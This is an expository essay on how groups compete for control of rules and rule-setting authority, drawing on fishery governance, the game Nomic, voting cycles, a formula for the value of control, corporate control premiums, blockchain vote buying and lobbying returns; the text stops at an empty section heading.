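# Competition for Control of Rules, Institutions and Rule-Setting Authority

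## What it means to control a rule

Rule-setting authority is the recognised or effective power to make, change or interpret rules that other people follow. Legislatures, regulators, courts, technical standards bodies and the committees of small clubs all hold it. Groups with different goals compete for it because rules affect who gets the things they want, such as money, territory or computing power. Most research on that competition concerns constitutions, regulation and shared natural resources. Artificial intelligence is a newer area of competition. Governments and companies contest who governs the technology, and AI agents have begun, in experiments, to write rules for themselves.

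A small fishery can illustrate most of the distinctions the subject needs. Five fishers, A to E, share a bay that can yield 100 tonnes of fish a year without depleting the stock. Once A lands a fish, A owns it and can eat or sell it. A may also own a quota that permits A to catch 20 tonnes this season. A committee sets the quotas, and an annual harbour meeting decides who sits on the committee and sets its voting rules. Owning fish or a boat is neither required for a seat on the committee nor enough to get one.

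The fish are an object-level resource, something people value for direct use or consumption. The quota is a right, and rights come from rules. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) sorts rules into three levels. An operational rule governs everyday actions, such as how much a boat may catch or what gear it may use in a given spot. A collective-choice rule determines who may change operational rules and how much agreement a change needs. A constitutional rule determines who may change collective-choice rules, and how. In the bay, the 20-tonne limit is operational, the committee's membership and voting procedure are collective-choice rules, and the rule that lets the harbour meeting rewrite that procedure is constitutional.

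Alaska's salmon and herring fisheries show why the levels matter. Under a system the state legislature adopted in 1973, fishers hold permits they can freely sell. An Entry Commission decides how many permits exist and can issue more or buy some back. A permit holder therefore owns a tradable asset but has no direct part in the decisions that make it scarce. Schlager and Ostrom attribute the power of collective-choice rights to this difference between exercising a right and helping to define future rights.

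### Formal authority and effective power

Formal institutions assign de jure power through votes and offices, such as a seat on a committee. De facto power comes from wealth, force, expertise or organisation, regardless of the formal rules. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, trace de facto political power to two sources. One is a group's ability to act together when each member would rather let the others take the risk, as medieval peasants sometimes managed when they revolted. The other is money, which a group can use to hire force or turn existing institutions to its advantage. Those who hold power also shape future institutions, so a group can use de facto power to gain de jure power. In their account, English merchants and landowners did this in the seventeenth century, after trade and changes in the land market had made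 them rich enough to challenge the king.

The Maine lobster fishery went through a small version of the same process. The state owns the lobster grounds and lets anyone with a licence fish them, but before 1920 the lobstermen of each harbour decided who could fish the waters they claimed, and they cut the trap lines of intruders. Boat motors then let men from the enclosed bays of southern Maine reach open water, where they wanted to fish because their home grounds gave them only a summer season. The open-water crews cut traps for a while, judged a permanent lobster war too expensive, and began to enforce the boundaries less strictly. Some harbours further north kept outsiders away. The lobstermen of Monhegan Island also persuaded the legislature to close Monhegan waters from June 25 to January 1, so the state's police then enforced a boundary that the islanders had previously defended alone.

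Things went worse in Valença, Brazil, where fishers had divided an estuary among different kinds of gear and drew lots for the best spots. The arrangement worked for decades. The national government then offered nylon nets to anyone who qualified for a bank loan. The established fishers did not qualify, but wealthy locals did, and they hired inexperienced crews who moved into the estuary. People shot at fishers and destroyed equipment, and everyone eventually abandoned the overfished estuary. Nobody had repealed the lottery, but it stopped being a rule when newcomers ignored it and no one could make them comply.

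Authority to make rules gives control only if people comply with them. "Laws and regulations must be enforced to become rules," Schlager and Ostrom write, and they add that users must also accept them as legitimate. If the bay's committee allots E 20 tonnes but cannot prevent E from landing 40, it has set a written limit but does not control E's catch.

### How authority differs from fish

Where people do comply, exercising authority does not use it up. A committee that sets fishing quotas this year can set them again next year, whereas a tonne of fish can be eaten only once. Heavy-handed use can still weaken authority by causing resentment. Schlager and Ostrom expect people who had no part in making the rules to doubt their legitimacy and try to evade the enforcers. A committee that decides well, however, may gain authority with use.

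Authority also reaches assets that its holder does not own. Suppose A, B and C form a majority on the committee and vote themselves 30 tonnes each, leaving 5 each for D and E. They have moved 30 tonnes a year out of other people's nets without buying anything. (Whether a seat on the committee is then worth more than the fish depends on how long the majority lasts and what it costs to keep.)

Unlike a resource such as fish, authority can be used to change the terms on which people hold it. Voters, for example, can vote to change who may vote. In 1982 the philosopher Peter Suber built a game around this fact, *Nomic*, in which changing the rules is a move. The game starts with 29 rules, 16 of them "immutable" and 13 "mutable". On each turn a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes, and the player throws a die for points. At first a change needs a unanimous vote. After two full rounds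 the requirement automatically drops to a simple majority, unless the players have already amended that provision.

If the five fishers play this game, then once a simple majority suffices, A, B and C can amend the mutable rule that gives each player one vote and give themselves three votes each. They then hold nine of the 11 votes. On a later turn, they raise the threshold for rule changes to nine votes. D and E can no longer affect any ordinary rule change, because even with two of the three insiders they have only eight votes. Each step is legal under the rules in force at the time. Suber's initial rules explicitly allow players to amend or repeal the very authority under which they make changes.

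The immutable rules give D and E some protection, since making one mutable takes a unanimous vote. But players can eventually change any rule in *Nomic*, including Rule 101, which requires them to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber insisting that Rule 101 should be truly unchangeable. Suber disagreed, because he had written the rule down precisely so that players could amend it. He thought that if they did, they would deserve the consequences.

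### Why losers turn to the rules

D and E have a motive to attack the rules even when nobody has rigged the voting. Suppose the committee divides the 100 tonnes by majority vote, any member may propose a new division, and each member votes for whichever proposal gives him more fish. Each division in the table below then defeats the one in the row above it.

| Division (tonnes) | A | B | C | D | E | Who prefers it to the row above |
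|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | (starting point) |
| First change | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Second change | 34 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 | A, D, E |
| Third change | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Equal shares again | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | B, C, D, E |

After four majority votes, the committee is back where it began. Political scientists call this a cycle. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that unless one artificially restricts what voters want, majority rule is almost always in disequilibrium, meaning that some majority would prefer a different outcome.

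Real legislatures do not cycle like this. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast attributed this stability to the rules that surround a vote. A legislature lets some committees block bills and gives some officers agenda control, the power to decide which proposals come to a vote and in what order. If only A may propose quotas, the sequence in the table never goes past the third change.

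William Riker argued that this explanation is incomplete because people also choose the surrounding rules. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". They are stable enough to study, but they come from the same preferences that produce voting cycles. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, a study of party government in the US House of Representatives, ranks this as the most important criticism of the Shepsle–Weingast approach. In the bay, if everyone can foresee that A's monopoly on proposals leads to 70 tonnes for A, while a rotating chair leads to equal shares, then a vote on the procedure is in effect a vote on how to divide the fish, and it can cycle in the same way. D and E cannot win a quota vote that A will never call, so their best option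 is to challenge A's right to call it.

Judging by the US Senate, this happens less often than the logic alone suggests. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, recounts that at the start of almost every new Congress from 1949, senators tried to ease the rule for ending debate, and that these attempts kept failing until a modest success in 1975. One obstacle was that ending debate on a rule change itself required a supermajority. Shepsle suspects that uncertainty also favoured the status quo, because a revised rule will apply to future bills that nobody can list in advance, and a senator who finds the rule a nuisance today may need it tomorrow. This fits poorly with Riker's broader theory, which, as Nurmi (1983) describes it in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, makes disequilibrium, strategic voting and agenda manipulation the pervasive forces in political change. Choices over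 rules can still cycle, but voters usually know less about how a new rule will affect them than about how a new policy will, so they hesitate. I would expect this hesitation to be weak in a five-boat bay, where everyone can work out the tonnages.

### Cooperation or imposition

One reason people set up rules, even though rules are so open to attack, is that everyone gains from them. Five fishers who race one another will empty the bay, but a quota they all respect leaves each better off. Shepsle and Weingast generalised the idea to political institutions, which Shepsle described as "ex ante agreements about the structure of cooperation". Weingast and William Marshall used it to explain the committees of the US Congress. They argued that legislators need their colleagues' votes for different bills, and that they avoid constant haggling and broken promises by giving committees fixed policy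 areas and the power to block bills.

The political scientist Terry Moe thinks this account is incomplete. In a market, people can refuse a deal they dislike, which guarantees that the deals they do make benefit both sides. Moe (2005) points out in *Power and Political Institutions* that the losers of a political vote can escape the result only by leaving the country. A majority can create an agency that serves its own interests, and the law will oblige everyone else to live with it. In *Nomic*, by contrast, one of the immutable rules lets any player forfeit and leave the game.

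Moe responds to two defenses of the cooperative view. The first is that the losers could pay the winners to drop a harmful rule, or the winners could compensate the losers for a useful one. But such bargains are hard to arrange and enforce, and winners who do not need the losers' votes have no reason to offer them anything. Losers who do pay to prevent a harmful rule end up poorer than they were before it was threatened. The second defense is that the losers may have accepted the whole constitutional system, including occasional defeats. Moe answers that most people were born into their political system and never agreed to it.

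Jack Knight argued that institutions are mainly by-products of conflict over who gets what. Moe welcomes this emphasis but notes that Knight's bargaining models leave out plain coercion, because they nearly always divide up gains and leave nobody worse off. Lloyd Gruber found coercion even among parties who sign willingly. He argued that Mexico would have preferred no North American trade agreement, but once the United States and Canada were going ahead, it could no longer keep the status quo, and joining was better than staying out. Moe thinks Gruber's idea is correct but his cases are debatable, because it is hard to calculate what each country expected to gain.

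The Maine lobster figures can support either side. The researchers James Acheson and James Wilson compared three defended lobster grounds with three neighbouring grounds whose boundaries were porous. Crews on the defended grounds caught 60 percent more lobsters per trap. They also earned an average of $22,929 a year against $16,449, though the income comparison rests on only 27 people. The difference looks like a clear return on cooperation, but the crews secured it partly by cutting other men's traps, and an average for the insiders leaves out what the excluded men lost.

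Moe's conclusion fits this evidence better than either pure view. Insiders have to cooperate before they can impose a rule on anyone, and the prospect of imposing it is a large part of why they cooperate. Whether an institution is mutually beneficial therefore depends on whom one counts, since the agreement benefits A, B and C but not necessarily the people they impose it on.

### Is a rule something anyone can hold?

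People who talk of holding, seizing or losing authority treat a rule as a kind of object. The economic historian Douglass North encouraged this view when he defined institutions as the rules of the game, constraints that people devise and then act within. Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert rejected it. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, quotes Calvert's claim that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution". In Calvert's view, there are only people who each do what suits them, given what they expect others to do. When those expectations become clear and lasting, observers call the pattern of behavior a rule. Game theorists call it an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone.

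Shepsle illustrates the idea with a childhood baseball game beside a creek. By custom, a ball in the water lets the runner advance one extra base. The boy who brought the bat and ball prefers to call it a home run, and he gets his way because he would otherwise take the equipment home. No rule gave him that authority, and he keeps it only while the other children want to keep playing and nobody else brings a bat.

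In January 1890, the Democratic minority in the US House of Representatives had been blocking business by staying silent during roll calls, so that the House appeared to lack a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. On one vote, 161 members said yes, two said no and 165 did not answer. Speaker Thomas Brackett Reed had the doors locked, told the clerk to record the silent members as present, and declared a quorum. House rules gave him no such power. A member appealed, but the majority set the appeal aside, and about two weeks later the House wrote Reed's practice into its rules.

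In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) use Reed's case to make the equilibrium view more precise. They begin with everything a player could physically do at each turn. An institution is the smaller game that remains after some of those options are removed, and breaking a rule means choosing a removed option anyway. The institution survives as long as no decisive coalition is both willing and able to replace it. Reed chose a removed option, and the coalition that could have punished him backed him instead.

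On this view, to control a rule is to be able, alone or with allies, to change what people expect of one another and to withstand the response of those who object. Formal office still matters greatly. When the Speaker rules from the chair, everyone hears the ruling and knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it easy to rally around, whereas the same words from a back bench would achieve nothing. We can therefore still say that someone holds authority, meaning that they occupy a position others expect each other to respect. But neither the text of a rule nor the title of an office secures anything by itself. Rule 101 of *Nomic*, which requires players to obey the rules, cannot make them do so.

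The equilibrium view has trouble explaining change. Greif and Laitin (2004) observe that if nobody gains by departing from a rule, change from within looks like a contradiction in terms, and most analysts have looked for outside shocks instead. Boat motors in Maine and nylon nets in Valença are examples of such shocks. Muthoo and Shepsle's version also needs a full list of possible moves before play begins, but people who rewrite their own procedures keep inventing new moves. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that some systems still need better formal tools, including those that change the rules for changing their rules.

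Riker's cycle suggests a partial solution. An equilibrium in Calvert's sense has to withstand one person acting alone. A division of 30, 30, 30, 5 and 5 does, since D can vote against it every year and change nothing, but it fails as soon as D and E make A a better offer. Three people together can therefore overturn a rule that none of them could change alone, and whoever can assemble those three and keep them together controls the rule. In the table, A joins three of the four winning majorities but still finishes with the 20 tonnes A started with, because none of those majorities stayed together.

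## When control of a rule is worth more than the resource it governs

The value of controlling a rule depends on how much the resource yields, what share of that yield the rule can redirect, how far people comply, how long control lasts (A's problem in the bay), and how much the holder values later gains compared with present ones. A short formula combines these five quantities.

Suppose the fishers in the bay form two crews, and whichever crew writes the quota rule takes 65 percent of the catch and leaves its rival 35 percent. Let R be the yearly yield, which is 100 tonnes in the bay. A crew gains 30 percent of R by writing the rule instead of letting its rival write it. This share, d, is 0.3 rather than 0.65 because the crew would have received 35 percent anyway. If both crews would write the same rule, d is zero and neither has a material reason to care who writes it.

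The crew collects this gain only as far as people obey. Let e stand for compliance, from 0 when everyone ignores the rule to 1 when everyone follows it. In the first year control brings the crew e·d·R. It brings the same amount in the second year if the rule survives, which happens with probability q. The crew also values a tonne next year at only a fraction δ, the discount factor, of a tonne today. The second year therefore adds δq·e·d·R, the third adds (δq)²·e·d·R, and so on. The whole series adds up to

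V = e·d·R / (1 − δq)

With full compliance, δ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the denominator is 0.145 and V is about 2.07R, so control of the quota rule is worth more than two years' catch from the entire bay.

Whether that makes the rule worth more than the resource depends on what counts as the resource. Someone who owned the bay with no risk of losing it would collect R every year forever, which is worth R/(1 − 0.95), or 20R, at the same discount factor. Control, at 2.07R, is therefore worth only about as much as a secure, permanent claim to 10 percent of the yield. A crew would gain by trading its authority for an equally secure title to 11 percent of the fish.

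Control is worth much more when it lasts longer. If q rises to 0.99, V rises to about 5.04R, equal to a permanent claim on about 25 percent of the yield. The increase of nearly 3R exceeds the original value, so a crew that has just won control should be willing to give up more to make it last than it would have given up to win it.

| Case | Value of control | Secure permanent claim worth the same |
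|---|---|---|
| Basic case (d = 0.3, e = 1, δ = 0.95, q = 0.9) | 2.07R | 10% of the yield |
| Rule survives each year with q = 0.5 | 0.57R | 3% |
| Rule survives each year with q = 0.99 | 5.04R | 25% |
| Half compliance (e = 0.5) | 1.03R | 5% |
| Yield grows 3% a year | 2.51R | 5% of the growing yield |
| The same rule governs ten equal bays | 20.7R | 103% of one bay |

### When control overtakes ownership

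In this example, even a rule that never lapses is worth only 6R, or 30 percent of the bay's value, which is d. Since neither e nor d can exceed 1, the power to divide a single resource can never be worth more than secure and permanent ownership of all of it. Control is worth more only when the alternative is partial, insecure or temporary ownership.

One year's yield, R, is the easiest benchmark for the value of controlling the rule, V, to exceed. V is greater than R whenever e·d is greater than 1 − δq. In the basic case, this requires q to be above about 0.74, a condition met by a rule that lasts four years on average.

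A more important case arises when the rule-writer can cancel the supposedly permanent claim. Suppose E holds a right to 10 percent of the catch for ever, worth 2R if the right is secure. If the crew in charge has a one-in-five chance each year of abolishing that right, its value falls to 0.1R/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 0.42R. Control, at 2.07R, is therefore worth about as much as an equally insecure right to half the catch. A crew that can abolish the other crew's rights and keep the fish also raises its own d, so the power to abolish rights makes control more valuable as well as making ownership less valuable.

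A single decision can be enough if it disposes of a stock rather than a yearly flow. In April 2022 someone borrowed a controlling stake in Beanstalk, an organisation whose members governed its treasury by voting with digital tokens, and voted to send himself $182 million from it (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2023, *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*). That vote could move the whole treasury, and software carried out the result, so d and e were both close to 1. It did not matter that q was close to zero, because he needed control for only one vote.

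Control of a rule is also worth more when the rule covers more resources. One committee may write the rules for many bays, while a quota right applies in only one. If the crew's rule governs ten bays of equal size, control is worth about 20.7R, slightly more than owning any one of the bays outright.

Growth in the yield raises the value of owning the bay more than the value of controlling its rules. If the yield grows by 3 percent a year, V rises from 2.07R to 2.51R, while the value of secure ownership rises from 20R to about 46.5R, because an owner will still be there to collect the large catches of the distant future and a rule-writer probably will not. But growth favours control where existing rights are for fixed amounts. If the fishers hold rights to 100 tonnes between them and the yield grows at 3 percent, the bay will yield about 134 tonnes after ten years, and nobody will own the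 extra 34 until someone writes a rule to allot them.

V falls in direct proportion to compliance, e, and greed can reduce compliance. If the crew in charge rewrites the quotas to raise d from 0.3 to 0.5, and compliance halves as a result, V drops from 2.07R to 1.72R. For the established fishers of Valença, e fell to zero, so their lottery was worth nothing, whatever its terms.

Control of a rule is likely to be worth more than a claim on the resource when the rule covers many resources or a growing unclaimed surplus, when people obey it, when it is hard to reverse, and when it can cancel the claim. The claim is likely to be worth more when courts or force protect it from the rule-writer, when control of the rule changes hands often, when people can evade the rule, or when rivals would have written much the same rule anyway.

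### What rivals spend to win it

Both crews want V and may spend money to get it. In the economist Gordon Tullock's simple model of such a contest, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets any money back. If one crew spends x and the other y, the first expects to gain V·x/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until another unit of money adds one unit of expected prize, which happens when V·y/(x + y)² = 1. Two equal rivals spend the same amount, so x = y and each spends V/4.

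In the bay, each crew therefore spends about 0.52R to win the right to divide the catches. Their combined spending is about 1.03R, more than a year's catch. A crew that cuts its spending alone does worse. If it spends V/8 while its rival spends V/4, its chance of winning falls from one half to one third, and its expected profit falls from 0.25V to about 0.21V. Both crews would do better to toss a coin and spend nothing, but each would have to trust the other to accept a loss, which is a commitment problem.

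Total waste rises with the number of rivals. If all five fishers competed separately for a prize of the same size, they would together spend four fifths of it. Unequal stakes reduce the waste. If one crew values control at V and the other at only a tenth of V, the keener crew spends about 8 percent of V, its rival spends less than 1 percent, and the keener crew wins ten times out of eleven. Low spending can therefore mean either that the prize is small or that nobody with much to lose has joined the contest.

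### What people have paid for control

Every company share carries a claim on profits, and a controlling block adds the power to run the company. Because buyers can value the two separately, sales of these blocks give one of the better market prices for control. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, collected 412 such sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. They compared what the buyer paid per share with the market price after the announcement. If a company has 100 shares, a buyer pays $12 each for 40 of them, and the other shares then trade at $10, the buyer has paid an extra $80, or 8 percent of the company's $1,000 value. This example leaves out a further adjustment that Dyck and Zingales make.

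Control was worth 14 percent of a company's equity on average, with country averages ranging from −4 percent in Japan to +65 percent in Brazil. Buyers pay such premiums for benefits that small shareholders cannot easily prove in court to be theft. For example, a controller can sell the company's output a little too cheaply to another firm he owns, or take elsewhere a business opportunity he found through his position. The figure can be negative because control can also hurt the controller, for example by damaging his reputation or making him legally liable if the company fails.

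These premiums are comparable with the 10 percent in the fishery, since both express control as a fraction of a permanent claim on everything. If a controller expects to stay for good, a premium of 14 percent suggests that he can divert about 14 percent of the profits. Control did not cost more on average than the company in any country. Premiums were lower where the law protected small shareholders, more people read newspapers and more companies paid their taxes. This fits the formula, because courts, journalists and tax inspectors all limit d. But the data cover only 39 countries, and many of these institutions overlap, so we cannot tell which of them lower premiums. Individual country figures also depend heavily on the method. Nenova, who compared shares with different voting rights, put the value of control at 23 percent in both Brazil and Australia, where Dyck and Zingales found 65 percent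 and 2 percent respectively.

Share prices may not reflect the full value of control, because some people simply like to decide. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured this preference in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In their experiment one participant, the principal, began with the right to choose between two projects and decide how much costly effort to put into the chosen one. More effort made success more likely, and the result also affected the payoff of a second participant, the agent. The principal could hand the decision to the agent, who might prefer the other project. She had to state the minimum effort from the agent at which she would do so. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it away should have been equally attractive to her.

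Keeping control and delegating each amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later the experimenters showed the principal both lotteries, without mentioning agents or delegation, and measured the certain sum she valued as much as each one. A principal who cared only about the payoffs would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7 percent more than the control lottery, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision. The result held across ten versions of the game, and the premium grew with the stakes.

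Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment and confirmed the result for individuals. Teams showed the same average premium, but in an exploratory analysis, teams that agreed easily valued control much less than individuals did, and teams with internal conflict valued it much more. A liking for control adds to V even when d is zero, which may help explain why people with similar aims still fight over who decides. In Bartling and colleagues' data, the premium was larger when the principal's and agent's interests were closer. But participants in these experiments chose one project with one partner, and a premium of about a sixth is too small to make up for a rule being short-lived or widely ignored.

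#### Votes for sale

Blockchain organisations are among the few institutions where votes are openly for sale. Members vote on how to run a shared service or fund, and their voting power usually depends on how many digital tokens they hold. Software often carries out the result, so decisions are nearly always followed.

Curve is an exchange for stablecoins, which are digital currencies meant to hold a steady value. It issues new tokens to people who supply money to its trading pools, and members vote regularly on how much each pool receives. To vote, a member must lock up Curve tokens for between one week and four years. Someone who locks tokens for one week needs 208 times as many as someone who locks them for four years to have the same voting weight. Curve's designer wanted voters to have a long-term stake in the exchange.

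Other businesses built a way around the lock. A service called Convex came to control 45 percent of all the locked tokens. It let holders of its own token, who commit for only 16 weeks, direct its votes every two weeks. A marketplace called Votium then let anyone pay these holders to vote for a particular pool, and payments through it had reached $248 million by March 2023. Lloyd and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes once the market had matured. They caution that this does not prove the payments caused the votes, since some voters may have supported the same pools anyway.

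The largest payer, a currency issuer called Frax, obtained votes in three ways. Locking Curve tokens cost it 5.1 cents a vote, locking Convex tokens cost 2.2 cents, and paying other voters cost 1.5 cents. Paying other voters therefore looks cheapest, even though it requires no long commitment. However, the comparison overstates the cost of locking, because Frax gets the locked tokens back and may sell them, while it cannot recover its payments to voters.

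A rented vote settles one fortnight's allocation, so q is zero and the buyer should pay no more than e·d·R for that fortnight. Rules that last longer should be worth more. Yet 2,555 addresses voted on allocations, while votes on which new pools could compete for tokens drew 24 addresses on average. Nobody was paying for votes on new pools, and perhaps most of those proposals were uncontroversial, which would make d small. Whatever the reason, the rule's higher level and longer duration were not enough to attract many voters.

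People also buy votes in elections for seats on governing bodies. In 2025 a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, to use 19.3 million votes to support a candidate for an oversight committee of Arbitrum, a blockchain network. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, according to the Arbitrum Foundation (2025), in *DAO Discussion*. LobbyFi, the marketplace that sold the votes, estimated that a winner would receive about 66 ETH in pay and bonus over the term. The votes would have been worth 5 ETH to the candidate if they raised his chance of winning by 8 percentage points, even if the seat gave him no influence. The candidate said he had not asked for the votes. A participant in the discussion noted that they moved him into the top five, but only the top three won seats.

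Prices like these measure what control costs to obtain, which can be far less than what it is worth. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi's staff set the price themselves, generally at 1 percent of the expected gain when a proposal has clear beneficiaries. Nearly all the Arbitrum votes on offer came from a single holder who was not using them, and someone who gives up nothing by renting out a vote may accept almost any payment.

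### Tullock's paradox

Politics outside blockchains has a similar gap. In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updated the figures. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year.

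The comparison exaggerates the puzzle, because most of the $2 trillion would have gone to the same people whoever won. The prize in the formula is d times R, and d may be small. But narrower cases are still hard to explain. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985, when Congress was voting on whether to keep their subsidy. The subsidy survived by 267 votes to 146, but by one estimate it would have lost by 203 to 210 without those contributions. It was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. Two equal rivals in a Tullock contest over $5 billion would have spent $1.25 billion each.

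Legal limits on contributions do not explain the gap. Only 4 percent of donations by political action committees, the funds through which companies and unions give to candidates, came near the $10,000 maximum, and the average was $1,700. Four in ten of the 500 largest American companies had no such fund.

#### Weak influence

Perhaps the sums are small because they achieve little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or were linked to less support for the donor's position. They also analyzed how often members of the House sided with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, from 1978 to 1994. In a standard comparison, an extra $60,000 from business funds moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing the member with one from the other party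 moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with his or her own record over time, the effect of money disappeared. Donors tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, so simpler comparisons overstate the effect of contributions.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most giving is a form of consumption, closer to charity than to investment. Individuals gave nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, in donations averaging about $115. Even 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics, close to the share of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns. Spending on races for governor rose with personal income, not with the size of the state's budget. This account is convincing for small donors, but corporate lobbying is not a form of consumption. Interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997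 and 1998, ten times what they gave through political action committees. By 2025 lobbying spending had reached about $5.3 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–2008, tracking each proposal even when legislators moved it from one bill to another. Congress enacted 45 of them. Four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) lobbied for or against most of the proposals. Disclosure reports gave each group's total spending but not its spending on each policy, so Kang used a contest model to infer those amounts.

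In Kang's model, each policy has some chance of passing before anyone spends anything, whereas in Tullock's, a player who spends one dollar wins the whole prize if nobody else spends. Kang estimates that a coalition spending $3 million to support a policy, with no other lobbying on either side, raises the policy's chance of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points. Spending the same amount against a policy lowers its chance by at most about 1.2 points, though that estimate is imprecise. Across the policies on which anyone lobbied, total spending changed the chance of passage by an average of 0.054 percentage points.

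Yet the coalitions earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent. The two findings are compatible because the policies were worth so much. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition, so a tenth of a percentage point was worth about $800,000. The coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on.

Such high returns do not mean that companies should spend far more. Kang's model assumes that each coalition spends until one more dollar would bring back only a dollar. The estimates also imply that the first dollars have much more effect than later ones, so the average return can be high while the next dollar earns nothing extra. Kang still suspects some barrier to the market, since lobbyists could apparently charge much higher fees. The estimates for each coalition also have wide ranges, such as about 80 to 319 percent for coal.

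Buzard, Canen and Saiegh, in *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern using different evidence. They used stock option prices from before the 2020 US election to estimate how much investors expected the result to move the share price of each of about 2,500 companies. Investors expected smaller moves for companies that lobbied, even after the researchers allowed for differences between companies that lobby and those that do not. In their model, the returns to lobbying diminish quickly and differ greatly between firms, and the benefits exceed the costs for only about a third of them, so the other two thirds may have good reason not to lobby.

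#### Cheap access

Lobbying may also bring large returns only to those who already have the right connections. De Figueiredo and Silverman, in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, studied universities that lobbied for federal grants written into spending laws. Universities with no local member on the committees that wrote those laws gained almost nothing, while those with a senator on the Senate committee received $11 to $17 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Kang thinks such figures may be too high, because they assume that a university that did not lobby would have received nothing and that universities did not compete with one another. Even so, the difference suggests that most of the value came from the committee seat, and that lobbying helped universities obtain it.

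Contributions seem to maintain firms' relationships with legislators. Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina (2026) found that firms lobby committees whose members they have already funded. When a legislator moves to another committee, the firms keep giving and begin to lobby on the new committee's subjects. This would explain why modest payments continue for years without a visible link to particular votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour with a legislator costs about $10,000, which is small beside an $802 million policy. But a meeting only gives a lobbyist a chance to persuade, and many meetings change nothing.

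#### Free riding

When a rule benefits a whole industry, each company is tempted to let the others pay for it. A company with a tenth of the industry's sales gets a tenth of the benefit from each dollar it spends, so it will spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The people a rule hurts have the same problem, but worse. The sugar subsidy cost consumers about $1.1 billion a year, but that was only four or five dollars per American, too little for anyone to travel to Washington to oppose it. The growers therefore had almost no opposition, and without much opposition even a huge prize can take little spending to win.

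The free-rider explanation suits sugar better than energy. The energy companies had organised into trade associations, and coalitions lobbied on both sides of 167 of the 538 policies. A tenth of the firms and associations accounted for 76 percent of the sector's lobbying expenditure. The companies had evidently solved much of the free-rider problem, yet they still spent only a few hundred thousand dollars on policies worth hundreds of millions. The weak influence of lobbying explains their low spending more directly.

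#### Threats that cost nothing

Some of the missing money may go through channels other than campaign contributions. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) added up campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the votes of employees and the value of political connections for the large American companies in the S&P 500. In 2015 and 2016 the total averaged about $7 million per company, or 0.05 percent of revenue. This is far more than campaign contributions alone and similar in size to a chief executive's pay, but much less than the 5 to 10 percent of revenue that such companies typically spend on research or marketing.

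It is also small compared with what a single rule can be worth. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* examined companies that had advocated for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement the United States abandoned after Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016. Their share prices fell by 1.68 percent, which is a loss of $840 million for a company worth $50 billion. These companies may, however, have had other reasons to fear the new president.

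Bombardini and Trebbi add that the most effective pressure may cost nothing. If a company threatens to fund a challenger in a legislator's next primary and the legislator gives way, the company never has to pay, and the threat doesn't appear in records of political spending. Those records also miss an industry's influence when legislators never introduce a proposal because they expect the industry to fight it. Kang's data start when a proposal appears in a bill, so they miss this influence too, and Kang warns that a ban on lobbying might therefore change policy more than the estimates imply.

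Threats to spend are hard to test because a threat can work without any money being spent. They could explain almost any gap between the value at stake and observed spending, so the size of the gap is not evidence for them. Threats also require a believable ability to spend, and a legislator who has watched one donor spend heavily has reason to take the next threat seriously. Elon Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 election, equal to roughly 0.25 percent of the revenue of Tesla and SpaceX, and Bombardini and Trebbi observe that he gained unprecedented access afterwards.

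The best-supported explanation for low spending on lobbying is that it has little influence, which is consistent with the formula. V is the value of writing the rule oneself rather than having a rival write it. In Kang's data, a lobbyist's spending buys only a small fraction of one percentage point in the chance that someone else will write the rule favourably, so low spending is little evidence of what control is worth. In the House data, replacing a member with one from the other party changed votes at least fifteen times as much as $60,000 did, and a company cannot simply buy that change from the legislator.

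## Why rivals struggle to share or trade control of rules

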